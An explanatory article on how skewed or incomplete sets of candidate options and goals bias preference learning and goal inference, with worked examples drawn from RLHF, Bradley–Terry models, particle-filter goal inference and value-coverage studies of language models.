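# How skewed sets of candidate goals bias the preferences a system learns from people

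## When a skewed set of candidates biases learned preferences

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that uses people's choices to estimate what they want. Online shops use clicks and purchases. Companies that train chatbots pay people to compare two answers to the same question, as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. People give feedback on a base model's outputs, a program fits a reward model to the feedback, and a training algorithm changes the base model so that its outputs score higher. In practice, developers then repeat these steps.

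People can only choose among the options they are shown. In a meal-planning app, for example, a language model suggests two dinners every evening, someone in the household taps one, and the app updates its estimate of the household's tastes. After a few weeks, the app starts ordering groceries without asking.

The *generator* is whatever produces the options. Here it is the language model, but in other systems it is a robot's planner, a recommender or a hand-written procedure. Each dinner is a *candidate*. In some systems, the candidates are instead possible goals that a program considers as explanations of what a person is doing. The *candidate distribution* is how often the generator produces each kind of candidate. The *learner* is the algorithm that infers preferences from the choices. It outputs a *reward function*, which scores every option by how much the person wants it. A reward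 model is a learned reward function.

Now suppose that the language model mostly suggests mild food because most of the recipes in its training data were mild. Often this skew has no lasting effect on what the app learns about the household's tastes. When it does, the app may underestimate how much the household likes spice, but it can also overestimate it.

### Two formulas for choice

Most of this work rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, trace back to Zermelo and to a later formulation by Bradley and Terry. If option $i$ has reward $r_i$ and option $j$ has reward $r_j$, the chance that a person prefers $i$ is a logistic function of the difference:

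$$P(i \succ j)=\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

If two dinners have equal rewards, a person has a 50% chance of choosing either one. If one dinner's reward is higher by 1, the chance of choosing it is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences in reward matter in this formula, so adding 10 to every dinner's reward has no observable effect.

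For longer menus the usual assumption is the Boltzmann choice model, in which a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

$$P(i \mid S)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{k\in S}e^{r_k}}$$

Here $S$ is the *choice set*, the options the person was actually choosing among. With two options in $S$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. Three dinners with rewards 2, 1 and 0 would get about 67%, 24% and 9% of the choices. Removing the third dinner raises the other two percentages but doesn't change their ratio. Many versions of the formula multiply each reward by a constant that represents how consistently the person chooses. Setting that constant to 1, as here, only fixes the unit of reward.

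### Why skew alone is harmless

A learner usually fits the rewards by minimising the log-loss, which is large when the fitted model gave a low probability to the choice that the person made. Write $p_{ij}$ for the true chance that the person prefers $i$ to $j$, and $w_{ij}$ for the share of all comparisons that the generator devotes to that pair. With unlimited data the loss is

$$L(r)=\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\Big[-p_{ij}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j)-(1-p_{ij})\log\big(1-\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big)\Big]$$

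The candidate distribution affects the sum only through the weights $w_{ij}$. Each bracket is smallest when the predicted chance $\sigma(r_i-r_j)$ equals the true chance $p_{ij}$. If a single reward function achieves that equality for every pair, it minimises every bracket at once, and therefore minimises the sum whatever the weights are. If a generator shows curry against stew a thousand times as often as curry against salad, the curry and stew term gets a thousand times the weight, but the same reward function still minimises the sum.

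Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a general version in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They show that the log-loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average mismatch between true and predicted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The mismatch is measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the true and predicted probabilities agree. If some Bradley–Terry reward can represent the preferences, minimising the loss therefore recovers the right probability for essentially every pair in the data.

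That result extends to a whole menu only if the comparisons link all the options, directly or through intermediaries. An app that compares soups only with soups and roasts only with roasts could add 10 to every soup's score without changing the loss. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that no amount of data settles the ranking between items in two unconnected groups. Han and colleagues restate a further requirement, due to Ford, for finite data. A finite best fit exists only if the options can't be split into two groups such that one group won every comparison between them. Otherwise the fit keeps improving forever as the gap between the groups' scores grows.

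Most practical learners also add a regularisation term, a penalty that pulls rewards towards zero. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) includes one because the fitting problem may have no solution without it when there are several annotators. The penalty makes the learned rewards depend on the candidate distribution again, because a fixed penalty has more effect where there are fewer comparisons. Suppose two options have true rewards that differ by 2, and the penalty is half the sum of the squared rewards. With 1,000 comparisons, split in exactly the true proportions, the fitted difference is 1.99. With 10 comparisons it is 1.44. Calling a skewed candidate set harmless therefore assumes that the penalty is negligible relative to the data on every relevant pair of compared options.

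Even under a correct model, skew reduces precision. Han and colleagues explain this with an analogy from electrical circuits, in which each option is a junction and each compared pair is a wire that conducts better the more often people compare the pair. The uncertainty about any two options then follows the effective resistance between them, which depends on every route through the network, including the direct wire.

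Suppose the app collects 900 comparisons among three dinners, A, B and C, that have roughly equal rewards. If the comparisons are spread evenly over the three pairs, the standard error of each reward difference is about 0.09. If instead 880 of them compare A with B and only 10 compare C with each of the others, the standard error for A against B falls to 0.07, but the one for A against C rises to 0.45. An error of that size would make a true 50% preference look like 61%. In a single dataset this error looks the same as bias, but unlike bias it shrinks as choices accumulate.

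Pukdee and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 16 items and a known reward function that the learner could represent. They skewed the distribution of rejected responses towards low-reward items in some runs and high-reward items in others. Extreme skews in either direction weakened the links between items, and weak links reliably went with poor accuracy. Strong links did not guarantee good accuracy, so link strength is more useful for predicting poor accuracy than good accuracy.

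### A learner that can only draw straight lines

The proof assumes that a single reward function achieves that equality. A hypothetical example illustrates what happens when none does. Every dinner has a heat level $x$ from 0 to 10, and the household likes medium heat. Its true utility is $-(x-5)^2$, which peaks at 5, but the learner can only fit a straight line, $r(x)=wx$.

Suppose the generator suggests only dishes at heat 1, 2 and 3, with every pair equally common. Their utilities are −16, −9 and −4, so the household nearly always picks the hotter dish, and the best-fitting line has a slope of about 5.6. When the app starts ordering by itself, it extends the line and buys the hottest food in the shop, at heat 10, where the utility is −25. If the candidates are instead at heat 7, 8 and 9, the utilities are −4, −9 and −16, the slope is about −5.6, and the app orders food at heat 0, where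 the utility is again −25.

Both datasets came from the same household, and neither contained a misleading choice. The app learned from a mild menu that hotter is always better, and more choices from that menu would only make it more confident. An even menu doesn't solve the problem either. When all eleven heat levels are equally common, the best-fitting line has a slope of zero, so the app learns no preference between them.

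If the learner fits a curve instead, $r(x)=ax^2+bx$, the original menu of 1, 2 and 3 is enough to locate the peak. The step from heat 1 to heat 2 is worth 7, so $3a+b=7$. The step from 2 to 3 is worth 5, so $5a+b=5$. Solving these gives $a=-1$ and $b=10$, a curve that peaks at heat 5, which nobody in the household ever tasted. The skewed menu no longer biases the estimate, but it makes it much less precise. If the learner misjudges the second step as 5.5, the estimated peak moves from 5 to about 6.2. The household also prefers heat 1 to heat 2 only about once in 1,100 comparisons, so measuring those steps well would take many dinners.

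Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) give a general statistical account of this in *Models as Approximations II*. They propose calling a fitted quantity well-specified when it does not depend on where the inputs were sampled. The slope of a fitted line is well-specified if the true relationship is straight. If the relationship bends, the fitted slope combines different local slopes, and how much each one counts depends on where the inputs were sampled. They expect misspecification to be "the rule rather than the exception" in real data.

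Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) give a closely parallel example for language models in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, so the trained model's probabilities imply a reward function. In the example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the language model has a single adjustable parameter. Moving the parameter in one direction raises the implied reward of the first response and lowers that of the second by the same amount. Moving it in the other direction does the reverse, and the third response's implied reward stays at zero. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, fitting them requires raising the first above the third, which pushes the second, the best response, to the bottom. The trained model then gets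 a lower true reward on average than the untrained one. If most comparisons are between the first and second responses, the best response ranks first, but the worst ranks above the middle one.

The derivation assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and its untrained model gives all three responses equal probability, so neither a shortage of data nor missing options can explain the reversal. But the derivation relies on training that keeps the model close to where it started, and its one-parameter model is far simpler than a real one.

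Modern reward models are large neural networks that can fit almost any single person's tastes, so they can largely avoid the straight line's problem. Their flexibility helps less when the choices come from many people who disagree, because the model still has to give each option a single reward number. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) let the reward function assign any number to any option. They still prove that, if no Bradley–Terry reward captures the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward changes with the candidate distribution. This can happen even when the candidates stay the same and only their frequencies change.

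A modest change in how common the candidate answers are can change which one ranks first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example from a survey question on how seriously people would consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. It scores each answer by how it fares against the others, first with all answers equally common and then after shifting a fifth of the probability among them. The shift changed the top-ranked answer. According to the paper, the ranking depends on these frequencies even with complete coverage and infinite data. The example is a single question chosen to make the point, so it doesn't show how often a modest shift matters.

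### Biased compared with what?

The rising line that the app learned from mild dishes works well for a kitchen that only cooks at heat 1, 2 or 3, since it puts all three pairs in the right order. With the same learner and data, the line does much worse over the full range from 0 to 10. Of the 55 pairs of heat levels in that range, it gets 25 right and 25 wrong, and the household has no preference on the remaining 5.

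A learned preference can be called biased only relative to a *reference distribution*, the mix of candidates chosen for judging it. Bias is the error over that mix that remains however many choices the learner sees. Pukdee and colleagues define accuracy relative to a stated test distribution, which may be uniform or may favour the responses one cares about. Casper and colleagues suggest that feedback data should ideally resemble what the system will meet in use, with extra examples of the kind that are difficult for the reward model. This means skewing the candidates on purpose, which is fine if the model is well specified.

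### Five routes by which bias enters

Departures from the harmless case come in by five routes, and a single project can suffer from several of them.

1. The generator serves as a prior over goals: when a language model supplies the list of goals that the learner considers, goals that it proposes often start with an advantage, and goals that it never proposes cannot win.
2. The candidates lack the variation needed to reveal the preference, as when a household that sees only heat levels 1 and 2 gives a curve-fitting learner one equation for two unknowns.
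3. No single reward that the learner can express fits the pooled choices, so the fit becomes a compromise weighted by the candidate mix (with several annotators, Procaccia and colleagues show, it follows average win rates, meaning how often each option is preferred across the others it could meet).
4. The learner assumes the wrong choice set, for instance by treating a tap on the lasagne as a verdict against the curry when the household had no rice and was never going to cook curry.
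5. People or the generator change during collection, which is hard to avoid in a repeated loop because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the optimised system can alter the distribution of future comparisons.

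## Inferring a goal from a list that a model proposed

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. A kitchen robot that sees someone fill a kettle, for instance, has to decide whether to fetch the tea or the coffee. The standard method is Bayes' rule:

$$P(g\mid a)=\frac{P(a\mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'}P(a\mid g')\,P(g')}$$

Here $g$ is a goal and $a$ is the observed action. The prior, $P(g)$, is how probable the goal was before the person acted. The likelihood, $P(a\mid g)$, is how probable the action would be if the person had that goal. To get the likelihood, many learners use a planner to calculate how well each action serves each goal. They then apply the Boltzmann choice model, under which people usually, but not always, take efficient steps. Researchers call this inverse planning.

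The sum in the denominator runs over every possible goal. That is manageable for a robot arm with five objects to reach for, but the number of goals can grow very quickly. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, note that 9 to 11 lettered blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words. The number of goals that can be written in ordinary language is unlimited. The learner therefore scores only the goals that some model proposes and gives every other goal a probability of zero.

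### Proposal counts as an accidental prior

Suppose a person is equally likely to have goal A or goal B, and a language model proposes A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. The person then takes an action that has probability 0.2 under A and 0.6 under B. Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%.

Suppose the learner samples 100 proposals and weights each one by its likelihood. The 90 copies of A contribute 90 × 0.2 = 18 and the 10 copies of B contribute 10 × 0.6 = 6, so A gets 75% of the total weight. Counting every copy gives A and B a prior of 90 to 10 that nobody chose.

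The usual correction is importance sampling, which draws samples from one distribution and reweights them to represent another. If $Q(g)$ is the probability that the model proposes $g$, each sampled copy gets the weight

$$w(g)=\frac{P(g)\,P(a\mid g)}{Q(g)}$$

Each copy of A now gets 0.5 × 0.2/0.9, or about 0.11, and each copy of B gets 0.5 × 0.6/0.1, or 3. The copies of A add up to 10 and the copies of B to 30, which gives A 25% again.

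Another option is to delete the repeats and weight each distinct goal by its prior times its likelihood. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) did this because the best proposers available, such as GPT-4, did not provide their proposal probabilities. In the example, this approach also gives A 25%. But a learner that deletes the repeats and then divides by $Q(g)$ would give A only 4%, because it would correct twice for how often each goal is proposed.

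Dividing by $Q(g)$ makes rare proposals very influential. Each copy of B weighs 27 times as much as each copy of A. If the learner samples only 10 proposals, there is a 35% chance that none of them is B, in which case A gets 100%. (Effective sample size, which a later section covers, is a way of measuring how few proposals are really determining the answer.)

It can also be hard to know $Q(g)$, because a language model often reasons at length before it writes down a proposal, and many different chains of reasoning can lead to the same one. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) has this problem with computer programs as candidates. Its weights use only the probability of the code, ignoring the reasoning before it and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. These approximate weights did about as well as exact weights for the sampled outputs,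 and both needed significantly fewer examples than equal weights did. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to goals, because a person's action rarely rules out a goal completely, as a single example can with a program.

Sometimes proposal counts are the right prior. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (2026) describes a method in which the language model's proposal probabilities are the prior by definition. $P(g)$ and $Q(g)$ then cancel, and weighting each proposal by its likelihood is correct. In the example, 75% would be the right answer if people really did pursue A nine times out of ten. It is unclear whether a model proposes a goal often because people often have it or because they often write about it. In the word-guessing study described below, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that a prior based on raw word frequencies from text matched people's guesses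 much worse than a flattened version did. Those guesses were about someone else's goal, so they are only indirect evidence of how common the goals are.

More evidence gradually removes the effect of a bad prior. If the person in the example keeps taking actions that are three times as probable under B, the learner that counts proposals gives A a probability of 75% after one action, 50% after two and 25% after three. The corrected learner reached 25% after one action.

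A robot that has to help immediately may not get three actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a task in which a person and a robot build one of two block shapes, and only the person knows which. For one shape, the person has a single best next move. For the other, that move is one of two equally good ones. Seeing it therefore favours the first shape by at most 2 to 1, however rational the robot assumes the person to be. If the person wants the first shape and the robot starts with a belief of $b$ in it, the belief after the move can't exceed

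$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This is below one half whenever $b$ is below one third, and the robot then completes the wrong shape whichever move the person makes. If a robot took its prior from proposal counts, with the correct shape at 10%, the probability it gives that shape would rise to only 18%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the person chooses moves partly to inform it. In the class of tasks they study, one move then identifies the goal, whatever the robot's prior. They assume that both shapes are on the robot's list.

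### Different wordings of one goal

Language models propose goals as text, and one goal can be worded in many ways. Suppose the list contains "make tea", "brew a cup of tea", "prepare some tea" and "make coffee", and the person has filled a kettle, which fits all four equally well. Weighting the entries equally gives tea a probability of 75%. If tea and coffee were equally likely beforehand, the probability should be 50%.

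Dividing by proposal probability doesn't solve this by itself. If each tea entry gets the full prior for tea, the three entries together still get three times the weight of the coffee entry. The learner has to merge equivalent goals and then give the merged goal one prior. If it also divides by proposal probability, it has to use the total probability of all the wordings.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people steer a robot arm with a joystick. A language model proposes many goals in parallel, each consisting of an action and an object, such as opening the oven. A language model then groups the proposals that describe the same action on the same object. Each group's starting weight is its share of the proposals, so three proposals for tea and one for coffee would start tea at 75%, even though the merged list has only two entries.

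Using proposal counts as a prior may be sensible if the language model can accurately predict what people do in kitchens. Fu and colleagues tested the system with 12 participants. On tasks for which the robot already had relevant skills, the system succeeded more often and took less time than two existing assistance systems. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred it to the alternatives, which included steering without help. But the existing systems differed from it in much more than their starting weights, so we can't tell from the study whether proposal counts were a good prior.

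Merging also doesn't address goals that overlap without being equivalent. "Make a hot drink" includes "make tea", so treating them as mutually exclusive would wrongly lower the probability of tea.

### Proposing and checking goals in Block Words

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues combined quick proposals with inverse planning, and divided by proposal probability. Their method is a particle filter, an algorithm that keeps a small set of weighted hypotheses and updates it as new observations arrive. They tested it on Block Words, a game in which an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses the word. After every move, the algorithm does the following:

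1. It proposes new words by completing a partial word, usually the one in the tower that the player has just added to. When the player puts "i" on top of "nk", it might propose "pink".
2. It weights each new word by simulating how someone would plan to spell it. The weight is the word's prior, times the probability of all the moves so far, divided by the probability of proposing that word.
3. It updates the words that were already on the list, multiplying each weight by the probability of the latest move. If the player now puts "t" on top of "p", the weight of "pink" falls sharply, because someone spelling "pink" would have no reason to bury the "p".
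4. It resamples the list down to a fixed number of words, favouring those with high weights, and merges identical words by adding their weights.

In the second step, the algorithm divides by the probability of the word given the tower the proposer picked, rather than by the word's exact probability. The proposer picks a tower at random and then completes it, so the exact probability would involve every tower that could have led to the word. This shortcut makes the weight noisier, but it is still correct on average.

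The experiment had 100 participants, each of whom saw eight of the 16 scenarios. The word could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell. The scenarios were divided into four conditions. In the easiest, completing partial words was enough to find the answer. Another included completions that made no sense given the earlier moves, like "pink" above. The "garden path" scenarios began with moves that suggested the wrong word, and the remaining scenarios had long or uncommon answers.

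Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the participants' guesses with three methods: the combined algorithm, exact inference over all the valid words (145 to 807 per scenario), and proposals with no inverse planning. They scored each method by how much its distribution over words overlapped with the participants', where 1 is a perfect match. The combined algorithm came closest, scoring 0.33 to 0.36 depending on how many words it kept, though they had tuned some of its settings to maximise this score. Exact inference scored 0.31 and proposals alone 0.30 to 0.32. All three methods fell well short of the 0.44 overlap between two halves of the participants.

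For a system that helps people, inferring the right goal matters more than resembling people's inferences. With the faster of two planner settings, the combined algorithm gave the true word an average probability of about 0.17 to 0.18, compared with 0.15 for exact inference and for proposals alone. When it kept two words, it took 0.08 seconds per move, while exact inference took 7.3 seconds. But its results with two words varied a lot from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.22, larger than the average. Keeping 50 words reduced the standard deviation to 0.05 without improving the average. A learner that samples only a few goals can therefore be badly wrong on a given occasion even if its weights are right on average.

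In one garden-path scenario, the early moves suggested "atom" or "custom". By the eighth step, both the participants and the two-word version of the algorithm still gave those words high weight. Larger versions tended to avoid this because they proposed more new words at every step, while people were slower to abandon their first guesses. Dividing by proposal probability couldn't have fixed the small version's error, because it only adjusts the weights of words already on the list, and misleading cues had filled the list with the wrong words.

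### Goals taken from a conversation

An assistance game is a formal model in which a person and a robot work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. In the usual versions, the person has one fixed goal from a known set. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) define an open-universe assistance game, in which the person has a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change as the two interact. Someone shopping for a cake might start by asking for ingredients, then decide on vanilla for 12 people, then add that it can't contain dairy. The reward is the number of current goals that the robot satisfies.

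Solving such a game exactly is intractable, so Ma and colleagues offer an approximate method called GOOD (GOals from Open-ended Dialogue). It keeps a list of possible sets of goals in ordinary language, which a language model extends and prunes as the conversation goes on. To rank them, GOOD repeatedly asks a language model which of two goal sets is more likely given the conversation. The winner gets two win points and the loser gets two loss points, with smaller adjustments for ties. A goal set with $W$ win points and $L$ loss points then scores

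$$\frac{W+1}{W+L+2}$$

This score is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a success rate. By default, GOOD acts on goal sets that score at least 0.85 and have a low enough variance.

These weights do not correct for how often the language model proposes a goal, since nothing in the formula represents proposal frequency. Proposing the same goal set ten times wouldn't directly raise its score if the list kept only one copy. But the score does depend on which other goal sets are on the list. As an illustration, suppose GOOD compares every pair, B beats A, and A beats everything else. With one other goal set on the list, A has two win points and two loss points, and scores 0.5. With eight others, it has 16 win points and two loss points, and scores exactly 0.85, enough for GOOD to act on it. Nothing about A or the conversation has changed. The language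 model just proposed more weak alternatives. (In the experiments, GOOD sampled 30% of the pairs, so the scores would be noisier than this.)

An earlier version of GOOD was closer to Bayes' rule. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) had a language model role-play someone with each listed goal, and used the probability the model gave to the person's actual words as the likelihood. For example, a request for something sweet is more likely from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles. The system ranked the goals by these likelihoods, which amounts to giving every entry the same prior. This avoids a prior based on counts, but doesn't solve the problem of the same goal being listed in several wordings.

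Ma and colleagues tested the later version on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding, with language models playing the users. They compared it with two agents that kept no explicit list of goals, one using the full conversation and the other a summary. At least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat both on task performance across the domains, at a slightly higher cost per round. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because GOOD had seven configurations while each of the other agents had one, and language models did most of the scoring.

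In both shopping and the robot simulation, human raters did not find the earlier version significantly better than an agent that worked from the conversation without listing goals. They did prefer it to a version that kept a list but asked a language model to pick the most likely goal directly. So calculating weights for a list of goals seems to help, but it is less clear that keeping a list helps at all.

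GOOD also had mixed results when another group tested it. For *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues ran 967 cooking simulations in which a simulated person stated preferences, such as wanting something sweet, and then made one of 30 recipes. GOOD's top guess was right 57% of the time. The group's own system, BALI, which also learns from the person's actions, was right 58% of the time without asking questions and 75% to 79% of the time with them. The systems differed more in behaviour, with GOOD leading to 13.4 unnecessary steps per run and BALI without questions to 4.9. Giving GOOD the full list of 30 recipes cut its unnecessary steps to 5.0, but its top guess was then right only 49% of the time, which is hard to explain.

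### Goals that the model never proposed

Reweighting a list of goals can't restore one that is missing from it. Enough evidence can overcome a low prior, but only if the goal is on the list. In one of the Block Words scenarios, the answer was "chump", and the moves were designed to suggest "jump" and "hump". Most participants didn't think of "chump" until the last step, and the two-word version of the algorithm didn't propose it until then either. Exact inference, which had every word on its list from the start, gave "chump" a substantial probability two steps earlier, despite its low prior.

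Ma and colleagues used 30 multiple-choice questions to test ranking candidates separately from proposing them. In one part, the candidates were four wordings of each of the five answers, so the right answer was always included. GOOD's pairwise ranking scored 100%, while asking a language model directly scored between 56% and 63%. In the other part, the candidates were generated from the question, with no guarantee that any of them was right. Pairwise ranking then scored 33%, about the same as the other methods. Because the first part used the same number of wordings for every answer, it couldn't have detected a bias caused by unequal numbers of wordings.

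Proposing a complete set of goals is hard even with a lot of evidence. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave language models a person's whole plan and asked them to name all the person's goals, including some the robot had not been told about. An answer counted as correct only if it included every goal and no others, and the models' success varied.

Some systems try to detect when the right goal is missing from the list. The earlier version of GOOD includes an "Unspecified Goal", for which the language model role-plays a person without being told what the person wants. If this explains the user's words better than every listed goal does, the system proposes new goals. Adding this option lowered accuracy only slightly in a multiple-choice test, from 94.4% to 93.2%. Fu and colleagues' robot stops helping when the user's joystick movements point away from what every listed goal would require.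 These checks work when all the listed goals fit badly, but they would be much less likely to catch someone spelling "chump" with moves that look like "hump".

Fu and colleagues also use a statistical estimate, called Good–Turing, to decide when they have sampled enough proposals. If $n$ is the number of proposals and $f_1$ is the number of goals proposed exactly once, the estimated coverage is

$$\hat{C}=1-\frac{f_1}{n}$$

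With 40 proposals and two goals that appeared only once, the estimate is 95%, the level at which their system stops. It estimates the chance that the language model's next proposal is already on the list, so it doesn't measure whether the list includes the person's goal. A model that only suggests tea and coffee would reach 100% after proposing each one twice, even if the person filling the kettle wanted a hot-water bottle.

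## Finding out what the generator leaves out

Reweighting can't restore a goal that no model proposed, and collecting more choices can't reveal a preference about something on which the candidates never differ. If every dinner in the meal-planning app costs £5, the household's choices contain no information about how much it cares about price, because the learner could give price any weight and still predict those choices equally well.

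A menu where every item has the same price is easy to spot, but two features that always vary together are harder to notice.

### Two features that move together

Suppose the app records whether each dinner contains chilli ($c=1$ if so) and whether it contains meat ($m=1$ if so). The learner fits $r=w_c c+w_m m$. The household's true weights are 3 for chilli and −1 for meat, so it strongly prefers spicy dinners and slightly prefers dinners without meat. But every spicy dinner that the language model suggests is a meat curry, and every mild one is vegetarian.

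The curry's reward is higher than the mild dinner's by 3 − 1 = 2, so the household chooses it about 88% of the time. With enough choices, the learner can work out only that $w_c+w_m=2$. Weights of 3 and −1, 1 and 1, or −5 and 7 all fit the choices equally well.

There is a general test for this when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Write $d$ for the difference between two candidates' features, and average over the pairs that the generator produces:

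$$M=\mathbb{E}\big[dd^\top\big]$$

If $v^\top Mv=0$ for some nonzero $v$, adding any multiple of $v$ to the weights leaves every prediction unchanged. In statistical terms, the data do not identify the weights. In the example, $v=(1,-1)$, because raising the chilli weight and lowering the meat weight by the same amount changes no prediction.

Regularisation breaks the tie. With a very small penalty on the sum of the squared weights, the learner ends up with weights close to 1 and 1, which have the smallest sum of squares of any pair adding up to 2. The equal split comes entirely from the penalty and the way the app records the features. If the app recorded portions of meat instead, and every curry had two, the learner would assign 1.6 of the 2 points to the meat and 0.4 to the chilli under the same penalty.

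Now suppose that the language model starts suggesting vegetarian curries and mild meat dishes as well.

| Dinner | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian curry | 3 | 1 |
| Meat curry | 2 | 2 |
| Mild vegetarian dish | 0 | 0 |
| Mild meat dish | −1 | 1 |

The app keeps ordering meat curry, although the household would choose the vegetarian one 73% of the time. It also rates the vegetarian curry and the mild meat dish equally, although the household would choose the vegetarian curry 98% of the time.

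The true and learned weights give identical predictions on the old menu, so testing the learner on held-out choices from that menu wouldn't have revealed the error, and collecting a million more wouldn't help. A few contrasting pairs, such as a vegetarian curry and a meat curry, would have revealed it. Ten choices between these curries would be enough to estimate the meat weight with a standard error of about 0.7, and 100 would reduce that to about 0.2.

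### A feeding robot that moved behind the head

Similar failures can happen with neural networks trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots. Causal confusion means the learner credits something that merely accompanies what the person cares about.

In one task, a robot arm had to bring a spoon of food to a person's mouth. The candidates were 324 attempts by a skilled controller with varying amounts of random movement added. A simulated human, a program with a known reward function, compared every pair of attempts, which gave 52,326 comparisons.

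In nearly all the attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it forward usually also brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned something more like "further forward" than "closer to the mouth", and its reward kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and went behind the person's head.

The reward model predicted 97.6% of held-out comparisons correctly. But a robot trained on it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. The learned reward gave the worse robot a higher score, 277 against 124, so bad luck in training the robot can't explain the gap.

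Unlike the chilli and meat example, the feeding data probably contained a few useful contrasts, and more data did help. The success rate was 6% with 780 comparisons, 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set. In an itch-scratching task, however, the full set raised success only from 0% to 1%, while a robot trained on the true reward succeeded 97% of the time.

A more flexible reward model isn't a reliable remedy either. Tien and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller reward model by their distance from the true reward, where zero means equivalent. The larger model was slightly closer on the kind of attempts used for training (0.21 against 0.23), but further away on the situations the robot reached after training (0.71 against 0.60).

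These experiments used small networks and no human judgements. The failure also depends on details of the set-up, since a learned reward led to 97% success in a feeding test in the same paper. Still, the experiments show that a learned reward can have high accuracy on held-out comparisons and fail as soon as a system optimises it.

### Twenty-one language models with similar values

The features that matter in a chatbot's answer are harder to list than chilli and meat. If two people write that they are struggling with a loss, one may want an answer that draws on their faith, while the other wants a secular one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta, tested whether language models offer that kind of choice.

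They used two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise autonomy and diversity.

The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and picked one of four answers. Seventy percent of the prompts were about two dimensions, traditional versus secular-rational values and survival versus self-expression values. For these prompts, two answers leaned toward opposite ends of the dimension, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer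 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta language model. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's position on a dimension was their average score.

Twenty-one language models then answered the same prompts. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged which way each answer leaned relative to the balanced one. Its judgments matched the researchers' hand labels 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side, while people in every country were spread across all four combinations. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values.

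The study's best-known figure is that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preferences. Zhang and colleagues computed it by taking the lowest score any model received on each of the two dimensions and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. This method counts people far above every model as aligned but excludes anyone just below the cut-off on one dimension. The figure compares average positions, so it doesn't mean that 41% of people liked the models' answers.

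People chose the default answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The default usually leaned secular-rational or self-expression, so one side often had two of the four options. The main analysis excludes choices of the default. Including them shifts people's scores towards self-expression, though many people in each country remain on the survival side.

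Leaving them out also makes the individual scores noisy. If the two dimensions had equal numbers of prompts, a typical American's score on each would be based on fewer than three choices, so some of the apparent variety among people is probably due to chance.

The study measures coverage as the share of prompts for which a set of four answers includes at least one that leans towards a given value. This measure doesn't depend on people's scores. When each model simply answered the prompt four times, average coverage was 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes answers less random, didn't change coverage in any consistent direction.

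Zhang and colleagues then had each model write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the instruction named neither. They call this method negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely to appear in the same set.

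Independent sampling is inefficient. If each answer has the same chance of being traditional, 15% coverage from four answers implies a chance of about 4% per answer. Reaching 60% coverage would take 23 independent answers to each prompt, which is more than people would want to read.

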